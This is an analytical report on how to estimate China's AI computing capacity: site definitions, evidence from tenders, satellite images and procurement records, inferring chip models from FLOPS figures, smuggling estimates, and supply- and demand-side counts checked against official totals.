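Pilz and colleagues considered four ways to define one AI supercomputer: chips in a single building, chips on a single campus, chips within a fixed distance such as 2 or 5 miles, or any set of chips able to train a large model together. They rejected the first because fast connections can link several buildings on a campus. They ruled out a distance limit because they rarely knew sites' exact locations. The last definition would have required network details that owners almost never publish.

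They therefore required each system to be on a single campus, but found this hard to verify, particularly for companies and for systems in China. Their paper reports leaving 28 entries out of the analysis, 20 marked "Unclear" because the system might span several campuses and 8 marked "No" because it most likely did. Elsewhere the paper gives the number excluded for this reason as 36, and only 36 fits its final count of 470 systems, so the smaller figures may come from an earlier version of the data.

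They also excluded 113 planned systems and 92 possible duplicates, meaning entries with more than about a 25% chance of repeating another. The team left out about 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns, because it couldn't tell whether the chips were in one place.

These exclusions make sense for a ranking of individual systems, but they understate a country's total because the excluded chips still exist. An assessor who wants both a ranking and a national total should keep two lists, one of confirmed campuses and one of capacity whose location is uncertain. Qingyang's 330 EFLOPS belongs on the second list until someone can divide it among its 11 buildings.

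### Evidence for individual sites

**Tenders.** Local governments and state companies usually have to invite bids, and a tender for one centre can reveal its location, budget and operator. ChinaTalk cites a count of at least 30 tendered AI computing centre projects up to October 2024, worth 27.5 billion yuan in total. Central purchasing is less helpful because the location of the equipment can be missing. China Mobile invited bids for more than 9,200 Ascend servers, which would hold roughly 37,000 to 74,000 chips at four to eight per server, but the order doesn't show which sites received them.

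**Energy and land records.** The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization lists the units to be inspected, including computing facilities, in an annex to its 2026 energy inspection notice. Such a list can confirm that a site exists and who runs it. It doesn't show which chips the site has, though some approvals do.

Analysts can use regional electricity data to check whether a hub's growth is real. People's Daily reports that electricity use by computing in the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, compared with 33.3% in Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei. This difference supports the claim that capacity is moving to Inner Mongolia, but the figures include ordinary servers as well as AI servers.

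Land records can help separate campuses. Qingyang has planned a computing park of 17,000 mu (about 11 square kilometres), 12 times the area of China Mobile's campus in Hohhot. A land certificate for one company's plot would show whether that company's buildings are next to each other.

**Operators' filings.** Listed companies disclose investment and sometimes capacity, but usually only as company-wide totals. Huawei and ByteDance aren't listed and publish less. Filings can also leave it unclear who has the chips, since one company may own a building and another the servers in it. For example, Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the data centres in Ulanqab, and that Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have also built computing infrastructure there. If Alibaba rents space from a data-centre company, the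 same hall could appear in both companies' figures.

Satellite images show when a building went up and how much cooling equipment it has. An analyst can use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the servers can use. Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that these estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed, and that some sites don't appear in any news report or database. Floor area is an even weaker guide, since the 100,000 cards in Zhengzhou occupy only 2,000 square metres.

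### Epoch AI's data-centre database

Epoch AI has stopped updating its GPU clusters dataset, in which Chinese entries were anonymous, and now directs users to its database of data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database uses satellite images and permits to check capacity and construction independently. It opened with 13 large sites in the United States, and Epoch AI plans to expand it to other countries.

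The unit of counting has changed too. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines a data centre as one or more nearby buildings that contain AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart and are not necessarily networked. A single entry can therefore include buildings that Pilz and colleagues would have treated as separate campuses. A zone with several unrelated operators, such as Qingyang, would need several entries.

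Epoch AI's database now lists VNET's campus in Ulanqab by name, at 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW of power for computing equipment in May 2026, and follows its construction building by building. That is 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.27 kW for an actual H100 and its share of the server. The images can't show which chips are inside, so from this ratio Epoch AI seems to have assumed chips less efficient than the H100.

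The satellite estimate for the VNET campus equals about 122 EFLOPS in dense FP16, which an assessor can compare with the official regional figures. Subtracting Hohhot's 120 EFLOPS from Inner Mongolia's 297 leaves 177 for Ulanqab and the rest of the region. The campus fits within that remainder but would account for more than two-thirds of it. If the estimate were too low by a factor of two, the campus would have 243 EFLOPS, which is more than the remainder. Both comparisons assume that the official figures include the whole campus and use the same number format.

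One detailed entry is much better than an anonymous one, but it covers only about 6% of the national total for June 2026. A site's absence from the database is not evidence that the site doesn't exist.

### Planned and operating capacity

Satellite images are most useful for distinguishing finished buildings from announced ones. Epoch AI expects the first nine buildings of the VNET campus to be fully operational only in late 2027 or early 2028, with two more to follow. Official figures are often less clear about what is finished. Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026) lists over 150 EFLOPS of capacity in Guizhou and 50 data centres "built or under construction". Dividing the capacity by the number of centres would give a meaningless average, because unfinished centres presumably contribute nothing to the 150 EFLOPS.

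The mistake is largest for sites announced in gigawatts. Global Times reports a planned total of 2 GW for Envision's campus in Ulanqab. If all of that power went to computing equipment, at 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent, it would support about 1,100 EFLOPS, half of the national AI total for June 2026.

China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) likewise reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 GW. On the same assumptions, that would be about 3,800 EFLOPS, well above MIIT's 2,592 for the entire country in September, so most of it can't yet be running AI chips. An assessor should record such figures as planned, with the announcement date, and leave them out of current capacity until there is evidence of operating equipment.

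## Identifying chips that an announcement does not name

After tying a performance figure to one site, an assessor still has to find out which chips produce it. Suppose a company announces a centre with 10,000 cards and 3 EFLOPS, or 300 TFLOPS per card. Four chips that Chinese buyers have installed in large numbers come within 7% of that speed:

| Chip | Format | TFLOPS | Origin | US export controls |
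|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FP16, dense | 312 | Nvidia | Since October 2022 |
| A800 | FP16, dense | 312 | Nvidia, for China | Since October 2023 |
| H20 | FP8, dense | 296 | Nvidia, for China | Since April 2025 |
| Ascend 910B | FP16, dense | about 320 | Huawei | Not an import |

The headline figure would be much the same for all four. The assessor wouldn't know how well the centre could train or run models, or whether the chips had entered China legally.

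### What the missing name conceals

Running a finished model depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, that is 70 GB. By commonly cited figures, the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H100 3.35:

H20: 70 GB ÷ 4 TB/s ≈ 17.5 milliseconds per token

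H100: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 20.9 milliseconds per token

The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 is slightly faster for a single user, although it has only about a seventh of the H100's peak performance. This advantage disappears when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of requests but has to repeat the arithmetic for each. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295. Above about 295 requests, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. The calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up, but it shows why Pilz and colleagues call the two chips comparable only on certain workloads. They recommend using FLOPS to judge training and memory bandwidth to judge inference.

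A FLOPS total also doesn't reflect networking speed. Nvidia made the A800 for China by slowing the links between A100s from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second without changing the chip's arithmetic performance, so a FLOPS total can't be used to determine which of the two chips a system contains.

Software affects how much of the advertised speed a developer can use. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite its higher theoretical performance. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In late 2024 the Chinese magazine Caijing, as translated by ChinaTalk, called domestic chips "usable" (能用) but not yet "good to use" (好用).

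The chip's origin determines whether US controls apply to it and who could cut off the supply. A Chinese-designed chip can still depend on foreign parts. Huawei's Ascend 910 series, for example, relied on memory from the South Korean company SK hynix, according to Caijing.

### Dividing performance by cards: the Xining centre

If an announcement gives both a performance figure and a number of cards, the assessor can divide the performance by the number of cards and look for a chip with that speed. The date, vendor and price then help eliminate candidates.

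China Unicom's data centre in Xining, the capital of Qinghai province, is a good test of the method because state television later disclosed who made the chips. Reuters' *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips* takes its figures from images that the broadcaster CCTV showed in September 2025. The centre had 3,579 PFLOPS from nearly 23,000 cards:

3,579 PFLOPS ÷ 23,000 ≈ 156 TFLOPS per card

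CCTV reported that all the cards were Chinese, which rules out two Nvidia chips that closely match this figure. The H20 has a dense FP16 speed of 148 TFLOPS, and the A100 reaches 156 TFLOPS in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format. An assessor who had only the total and the number of cards would probably have picked the H20.

The date would have raised some doubt that the chips were Nvidia H20s. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, which ended in July 2025, but China Unicom could have bought some earlier. The buyer is a better clue, since China Unicom is a state company and Beijing was then warning domestic firms against Nvidia chips.

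Price is less useful for identifying the chips. Reuters values the data centre at $390 million, or about $17,000 for each card installed so far. C4ADS (2026), an American research nonprofit, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Xining is therefore unlikely to have 23,000 chips of that class, but it could have the cheaper H20. It is also unclear what the $390 million covers, though it is probably not the whole project. The finished centre is supposed to have 20,000 PFLOPS, which would take about 128,000 cards at the present average speed. That would leave only $3,000 per card for chips, buildings and everything else.

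Knowing the makers still doesn't give the speed of each chip. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, supplied about 72% of the cards, and the rest came from companies including MetaX, Biren and Zhonghao Xinying. Therefore:

0.72 × speed of T-Head's card + 0.28 × average speed of the others = 156 TFLOPS

| Average speed of the other cards (TFLOPS) | Implied speed of T-Head's card (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| 320 | 92 |
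| 156 | 156 |
| 100 | 178 |
| 0 | 216 |

The last row is impossible in practice but gives an upper limit. That limit depends on the number format of the total, which neither Reuters nor the broadcast figures it quotes specify. If the total is in dense FP16, T-Head's card can't exceed 216 TFLOPS. If it is in an 8-bit format and the cards run half as fast in FP16, the FP16 limit is 108 TFLOPS.

This limit helps interpret a later claim about the chip. T-Head named it the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026, four months after the broadcast, according to 环球网's *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相 “通云哥”黄金三角浮出水面*. Industry insiders told the Chinese news site that its overall performance was better than the A800's and equal to the H20's. An A800 reaches 312 TFLOPS in dense FP16, so the insiders can't have meant arithmetic speed in that format, unless CCTV's total was in a more precise one. They may have meant memory and networking.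 EEFocus' *国产 AI 芯片 “破局”,央视曝光平头哥、华为追平英伟达,全球算力格局重塑* (2025) summarises a comparison that CCTV showed on screen, in which T-Head's chip has 96 GB of memory against the A800's 80, and links of 700 gigabytes a second against 400. The H20 also has 96 GB of memory, but of a newer type, and links of 900 gigabytes a second.

The same on-screen table has also caused confusion about which chips are installed at Xining. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910B among them. But Huawei is not among the suppliers Reuters names, and the table compares domestic chips with Nvidia's without showing which were installed. Until better evidence appears, an assessor should leave Huawei out of the Xining record.

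The many articles that repeat the 3,579 PFLOPS figure also don't confirm it, because they all trace back to one broadcast. Technology Magazine's *China Unicom Unveils Massive Data Hub with Chinese AI Chips* gives the same numbers and cites Reuters, which got no comment from China Unicom or the chipmakers.

### Mixed chips and missing card counts

With two known models, an assessor can still work out the mix. Suppose a centre has 10,000 cards and 5 EFLOPS in dense FP16, all from Ascend 910Bs (0.32 PFLOPS) and 910Cs (0.78 PFLOPS). If x is the number of 910Cs:

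0.32 × (10,000 − x) + 0.78 × x = 5,000 PFLOPS

x ≈ 3,900

Adding a third model makes the mix impossible to determine, because many combinations give the same total. The average of 500 TFLOPS also matches none of the chips present, so an assessor who didn't suspect a mix might look for a 500-TFLOPS chip.

Many announcements also leave out the number of cards. CAICT gives only the computing capacity of China Mobile's centre in Harbin, 6.93 EFLOPS. In dense FP16, that could be about 7,000 H100s, 8,900 Ascend 910Cs, 21,700 Ascend 910Bs or 46,800 H20s. Evidence about the buyer makes some of these more likely. China Mobile's large tenders for Ascend servers could have supplied enough 910Bs to fill the Harbin centre. ChinaTalk also relays reports that 85% of the computing infrastructure China Mobile built in 2024 used domestic chips.

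Shipment dates help to distinguish the Ascend 910B from the 910C. SemiAnalysis estimates that most of the 507,000 Ascends Huawei produced in 2024 were 910Bs, and that 653,000 of the 805,000 for 2025 were 910Cs. An Ascend system that opened in 2024 is therefore more likely to have 910Bs. For Harbin, this evidence supports little more than "probably Ascend, possibly 910B", which an assessor should record as an inference, not as a disclosure by China Mobile.

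### Contracts, approvals and listing documents

A school's contract can be more specific about chips than the announcement of a national cluster. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) looked for mentions of data centres in about 420,000 projects approved by authorities in Xinjiang. One contract, for a 796,900-yuan surveillance system at a vocational school, lists an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 or an AMD Radeon RX 7600 for the dormitory attendance platform and an RTX 3050 for video editing. These are ordinary graphics cards below the export-control threshold. The contract doesn't show which of the two cards the school received for the attendance platform. Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, warns against inferring wider patterns from the case studies.

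Other contracts leave the equipment details to separate documents. The police in Shanghai's Jiading district agreed to pay 1,747,000 yuan for computing equipment, but their contract refers to the tender and the bid for the model, manufacturer, origin, unit price and quantity. Such a contract gives an assessor the buyer, the seller and the total price, and the tender is the next document to look for.

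A Chinese server brand in a tender is also weak evidence that the chips inside are Chinese. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the business-intelligence firm WireScreen. Many notices listed Nvidia products openly, but American chips were frequently disguised inside "domestic" server systems.

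Such searches find only a small part of the chips that buyers have. The 56 chips in the C4ADS study come from six months of records and include only chips that the documents name, some of them in multimillion-dollar contracts for other things. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is in the hundreds of thousands. Procurement records can prove that a particular buyer ordered a particular chip, but they can't be used to estimate how many chips buyers have in total.

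If a chipmaker's listing documents disclose sales by product or customer, an assessor can use them to check whether it could have supplied the centre. Enflame, one of the companies from which China Unicom plans to buy more chips for Xining, has applied to list in Shanghai. Its April 2026 reply to the exchange's questions begins with its products and competitors.

Sometimes the only source is a leak. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips for inference at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the matter. The report is unusually detailed, but it describes a plan that depends on Huawei's production, and the chips would make up only part of the site's eventual capacity.

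### The planned data centres in Xinjiang

Bloomberg's investigation of July 2025 used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in dozens of data centres in China's western desert, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The problem was the opposite of the one in the Xining case, because the documents named the chips but nobody could show that the owners had them.

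Tom's Hardware reports that 80,500 of the chips were for Yiwu County in Xinjiang. One company, Nyocor, planned 625 servers with H100s, starting with 250. At eight chips per server, that is 5,000 H100s (4.9 EFLOPS in dense FP16), including 2,000 (2.0 EFLOPS) in the first phase. Few Chinese announcements allow such a direct calculation.

An estimate can use the wrong number format even when the chip is known. Tom's Hardware also equates 24,000 PFLOPS with 12,000 H100s, or 2,000 TFLOPS per chip, which is about the H100's speed in dense FP8 or sparse FP16. In dense FP16, the same total would take about 24,300 H100s.

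Bloomberg confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The Decoder notes that the project documents contain no information on how the owners would obtain the chips. US officials doubted that China could secure so many. Nvidia replied that smuggled products don't support scalable or efficient data centres, but the company has an interest in playing down smuggling.

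The word "secures" in Asia Business Daily's headline is therefore wrong, and the article describes the chips as scheduled for installation. If all 115,000 were in the H100's class, they would provide about 114 EFLOPS, or 14% of the national total that MIIT reported for June 2025. An assessor should record them as planned rather than current capacity. Approval documents may also overstate what a company expects to get, since an applicant could have reason to name the most impressive chip when asking for land and power.

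### Why owners leave out the chip

Well-documented events might have made Chinese owners more secretive, but there is little documentation of the owners' motives. The US Commerce Department put Sugon on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named, in June 2019. It added seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies in April 2021, citing their support for military modernisation. According to Pilz and colleagues, announcements of Chinese supercomputers had frequently led to such sanctions. In 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500.

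The order of events fits owners having withdrawn from the Top500 to avoid sanctions, but this remains an inference. Pilz and colleagues write that the sanctions "likely" caused China to release less information, and that owners left the list "presumably" to reduce scrutiny. The withdrawal is also incomplete, since LineShine is at the top of the ranking.

Many organisations in the industry would have reason to worry about sanctions. Strider and SCSP (2025), a joint report by an American intelligence company and a Washington think tank, found that at least 88 of 856 entities (about 10%) involved in China's AI data-centre construction had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or US-sanctioned organisations. This figure does not measure how many withheld information because of those ties.

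Some companies still publicize their systems after being sanctioned. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon exhibited its 100,000-card cluster in Shanghai in July 2026. A company already on the Entity List may feel it has little left to lose, and it may also want to advertise chips whose supply American rules cannot cut off.

The export controls in place since October 2022 may have given owners another reason not to name their chips. Owners of smuggled chips have an obvious reason to hide them, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that owners may also want to avoid attention for chips they imported legally. Their dataset includes only about 2,000 of the more than 200,000 A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought, although Nvidia designed both for legal sale in China. An owner's failure to name a chip is therefore weak evidence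 that the owner broke the law. The controls also didn't stop every owner from naming chips, since many military buyers named restricted Nvidia chips in public notices.

An owner may now be hiding Nvidia chips from Beijing as much as from Washington. Quartz (2026) reports that China has directed its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips and has barred foreign AI chips from data-centre projects with any state funding. Domestic chips, however, are good publicity, and owners have named Alibaba's Zhenwu and Huawei's Ascend 910C when announcing clusters in 2026. Unnamed chips in a new state-funded centre are not necessarily foreign, because the Harbin example shows that state companies also leave chips unnamed when the available evidence points to domestic ones.

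The simplest explanation for an unnamed chip is commercial confidentiality, and comparison with American companies supports it. Google reportedly acquired 170,000 H100s in 2024, but Pilz and colleagues could place only about 8,000 in a known system. For ByteDance, they could place about 8,000 of 310,000 comparable chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face's study of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, found that Chinese and American developers seldom disclose their training hardware. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose documentation mentioned using Huawei's Ascend chips. Other Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, reportedly use them without disclosing it.

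### Whether secrecy has increased

Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese systems to their dataset for 2021 and 2022, then more for 2024. The drop followed the sanctions on supercomputing organizations and began before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have started it. The later increase is hard to reconcile with steadily growing secrecy, and the dataset's estimated share of Chinese capacity never fell below about 10%.

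These numbers are only weak evidence about secrecy, though. Owners built many more AI clusters in 2024, so the number of disclosed systems could rise even if a smaller share of owners disclosed theirs. The dataset's threshold for inclusion also rises with each new record machine, which excludes some systems that would have qualified the year before.

A system can enter the dataset without its chip model. If a city used to announce "2,000 A100s" and now announces "624 PFLOPS", the number of systems and their total performance stay the same, but the chip model is missing. A better test of disclosure would be the share of Chinese entries that include a chip model each year. Pilz and colleagues don't report that share, and outsiders can't calculate it from the public data.

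### What researchers conceal

Epoch AI's public dataset, *GPU clusters*, leaves out the names and source links of Chinese systems. Epoch AI keeps the full records private but may share them with trusted researchers on request.

Epoch AI had some grounds for caution. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank research had prompted Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese databases. One of the reports, according to BNN Bloomberg, used thousands of purchasing records to study the Chinese military's access to American AI chips. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published it, confirmed that it was notified in March 2023 of changes to its access to CNKI, a large Chinese academic database. CNAS, another think tank, acknowledged in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that its own work had reportedly contributed to the restrictions.

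The Journal's account comes closest to documenting a motive for withholding information, but it concerns the government's control of databases, not a company leaving a chip out of a press release. Pilz and colleagues withheld their search method because of censored and malware-infected websites. They cite the Journal for this too but give no example, so a reader can't tell how often it has happened.

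According to Epoch AI's documentation, chip type is available for 283 of 482 public records, owner for 284, source links for 286 and performance for 95%. The first three counts are nearly equal, which suggests that the same records are missing all three fields, probably because Epoch AI emptied them for Chinese systems. This makes the work harder to replicate, because when a record has no chip type, a reader can't tell whether the original announcement omitted it or Epoch AI removed it.

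Rounding also makes the division method too imprecise to identify a chip. Rounded to one significant figure, Xining's 3,579 PFLOPS and 23,000 cards would become 4,000 PFLOPS and 20,000 cards, or 200 TFLOPS per card instead of 156. The rounded values are consistent with anything between 140 and 300 TFLOPS per card, a range that includes the H20's performance in both FP16 and FP8. Without names or links, outsiders also can't check for duplicates, find corrections or see whether someone misread the number format.

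Epoch AI's newer database names its Chinese sites and relies on satellite images, which website owners in China cannot delete. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW of power for computing equipment, and Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI infers the chips from company disclosures, when the buildings opened and which chips were available then, and it lists its steps so that others can challenge them.

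Epoch AI expects a sixth building, which can reportedly hold 100,000 cards of Huawei's Ascend 950 series, to open in February 2028. It assumes the cards will be the 950DT model because of the opening date. It then multiplies the number of cards by 76%, the rack occupancy rate reported for the surrounding district, to get 76,000 chips. These add about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half an H100 per chip. The occupancy adjustment is questionable because the district's rate includes other companies' half-empty halls. Huawei might fill its own building completely, which would add about 49,000 H100-equivalents instead.

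## Checking official totals against chip supply and demand

China can't run more AI chips than it has made, bought or smuggled. Several researchers have counted those chips from company accounts, court cases and press reports, largely without official capacity figures. Their counts are rough, but an assessor can use them to check both the size and growth of MIIT's total.

### H100-equivalents

A count that adds Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips together needs a common unit, and most researchers use the H100-equivalent (H100e). In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the number of H100e is a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. For chips without an 8-bit format, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead:

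H20: 296 TFLOPS (FP8) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e

Ascend 910C: 780 TFLOPS (FP16) ÷ 989 ≈ 0.79 H100e

Most AI chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit formats, so comparing a chip with the H100 usually gives a similar result in either format. An assessor can therefore convert official totals directly by treating one H100e as 0.989 PFLOPS in dense FP16, which makes 1,000 EFLOPS about 1.01 million H100e.

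H100 equivalents (H100e) have the same weaknesses as FLOPS. China's 1.5 million H20s come to only 224,000 H100e, although the H20's fast memory makes it a strong inference chip. The count for Huawei's Ascend 950DT varies even more with the measure used. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 240,000 of them in 2026 using Chinese-made memory. They equal about 120,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but nearly 290,000 in memory bandwidth. Software can also limit the usefulness of Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascends, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

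### ChinaTalk's supply count

The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have*, which Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026. It has four parts:

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia and AMD accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, press reports, simulation |
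| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Analysts' estimates, company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Press reports, tenders, simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count because the sellers are publicly traded companies that report their revenue. Besides the H20s, Zakaria counts about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and didn't report how many went to China.

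Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-made computing power, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's T-Head is second, but its 470,000 chips add only 70,500 H100e. Zakaria's figures for several smaller makers stop around mid-2025, and he leaves out the smallest ones because they publish no specifications, so the total for Chinese-made chips is probably somewhat low. However, he doesn't subtract chips that have broken down, which raises the total.

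For smuggled chips in 2024, Zakaria took the CNAS think tank's estimate of 140,000 and treated every chip as an H100. Epoch AI notes that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, and puts the CNAS figure at 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain input many times and reports the spread of results. The median was initially 240,000 H100e. After US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, he raised the lower bound, and the median rose 30% to 312,000.

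Zakaria considers the rented chips the weakest part of his estimate. He assigned ranges to known overseas clusters, the largest of which Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. Chinese access to such chips may also shrink. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Washington moved in November to restrict chip sales to overseas data centres that could give Chinese companies remote access.

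The rented chips don't matter for checking MIIT's total, because they are outside China. For chips inside the country, the estimate of smuggled chips is by far the least certain, with a high end seven times its low end.

ChinaTalk's range for the total is also not a true 90% range. The four lower ends add up to 1.75 million H100e and the four upper ends to 4.82 million, so Zakaria evidently summed them. The total would reach either end only if all four parts were near the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the true 90% range is narrower.

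### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the quantity twice, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from chips on sale in China.

The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly 90% of that computing power. The evidence in Megaspeed's case is that it reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers there, and Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips having gone there.

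Epoch AI then scales up the cases to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure partly inspired by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The detection rate is the biggest source of uncertainty, since plausible values range from 10% to 80%.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters' accounts suggest that 38 to 150 vendors operated in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and adjusts for the rest.

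The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale model 700,000. Both have a long tail of very high values, so blending them gives 660,000 even though Epoch AI puts more weight on the lower one. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree less about the number of chips than about the mix of chip models. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk about 378,000, but Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were Nvidia's B200 or B300, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s.

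The estimates aren't fully independent, because both build on the CNAS work. Trade statistics provide some separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers with the same computing power per dollar as Supermicro's, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Some were probably ordinary servers, though, and two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons.

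Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the number of chips inside China from 1.82 million to 2.03 million H100e.

### The demand-side estimate

The day after the supply count came out, ChinaTalk published Nick Corvino's estimate, which starts from the work Chinese AI systems do. Corvino and Zakaria didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

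Corvino first estimates that serving users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest category is business use through programming interfaces, at 50,000. He derives that figure from OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, a guess at the rest of the American market, and an assumption that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Recommendation systems such as Douyin's take 30,000, and a mixed group including surveillance, military and industrial uses takes 45,000. He is least confident in that last figure. Serving 300 million casual chatbot users takes only about 1,000 H100e.

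For training, he starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50% for likely underreporting. He uses the result to estimate the work of five large laboratories, ten medium-sized ones, state bodies and others, which comes to 298 million H100e-hours a year. The final steps are:

| Step | Calculation | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% utilisation | 431,000 |
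| Chips needed for training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 available hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 20% utilisation | 2.8 million |

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the estimate by five. The 20% figure comes from conversations and the range that others commonly propose. The fleet would be 1.9 million H100e at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

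The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. Spread over a full year, the training work is equivalent to 34,000 H100e running continuously. Applying the 20% to the work itself gives:

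(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.36 million H100e

That is about half the published result. The 2.8 million can be correct only if the 20% means the share of purchased chips that have entered regular service. Four out of five purchased chips would then be in transit, in reserve or still being set up, which is hard to believe in a country short of chips.

However, the estimate of the workload could be too low. A reader of the article cited an official statement that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, this would take 7.3 million H100e running continuously, about 30 times his inference figure. His rate is probably too low for efficient systems. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, one Nvidia GB300 chip produced between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software. If such a chip counts as 2.5 H100e, 140 trillion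 tokens a day would need between 440,000 and 2.1 million H100e.

The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates therefore deserves little weight. They are based on different evidence, so a fleet as small as 300,000 H100e or as large as 30 million is unlikely. But reasonable changes to the demand assumptions can halve or double the result, so a match to the first decimal place is mostly luck. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

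### Testing the level

MIIT's total of 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 converts to 1.90 million H100e in dense FP16. ChinaTalk's figures for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips add up to 1.82 million, a difference of under 5%.

Most of Zakaria's data end in 2025, so the official total for December is a fairer comparison, though it matches a little less closely. That total, 1,590 EFLOPS, equals 1.61 million H100e, 12% below ChinaTalk's count and 21% below the version with Epoch AI's smuggling figure. An official total somewhat below supply is expected because, as Epoch AI notes, chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation.

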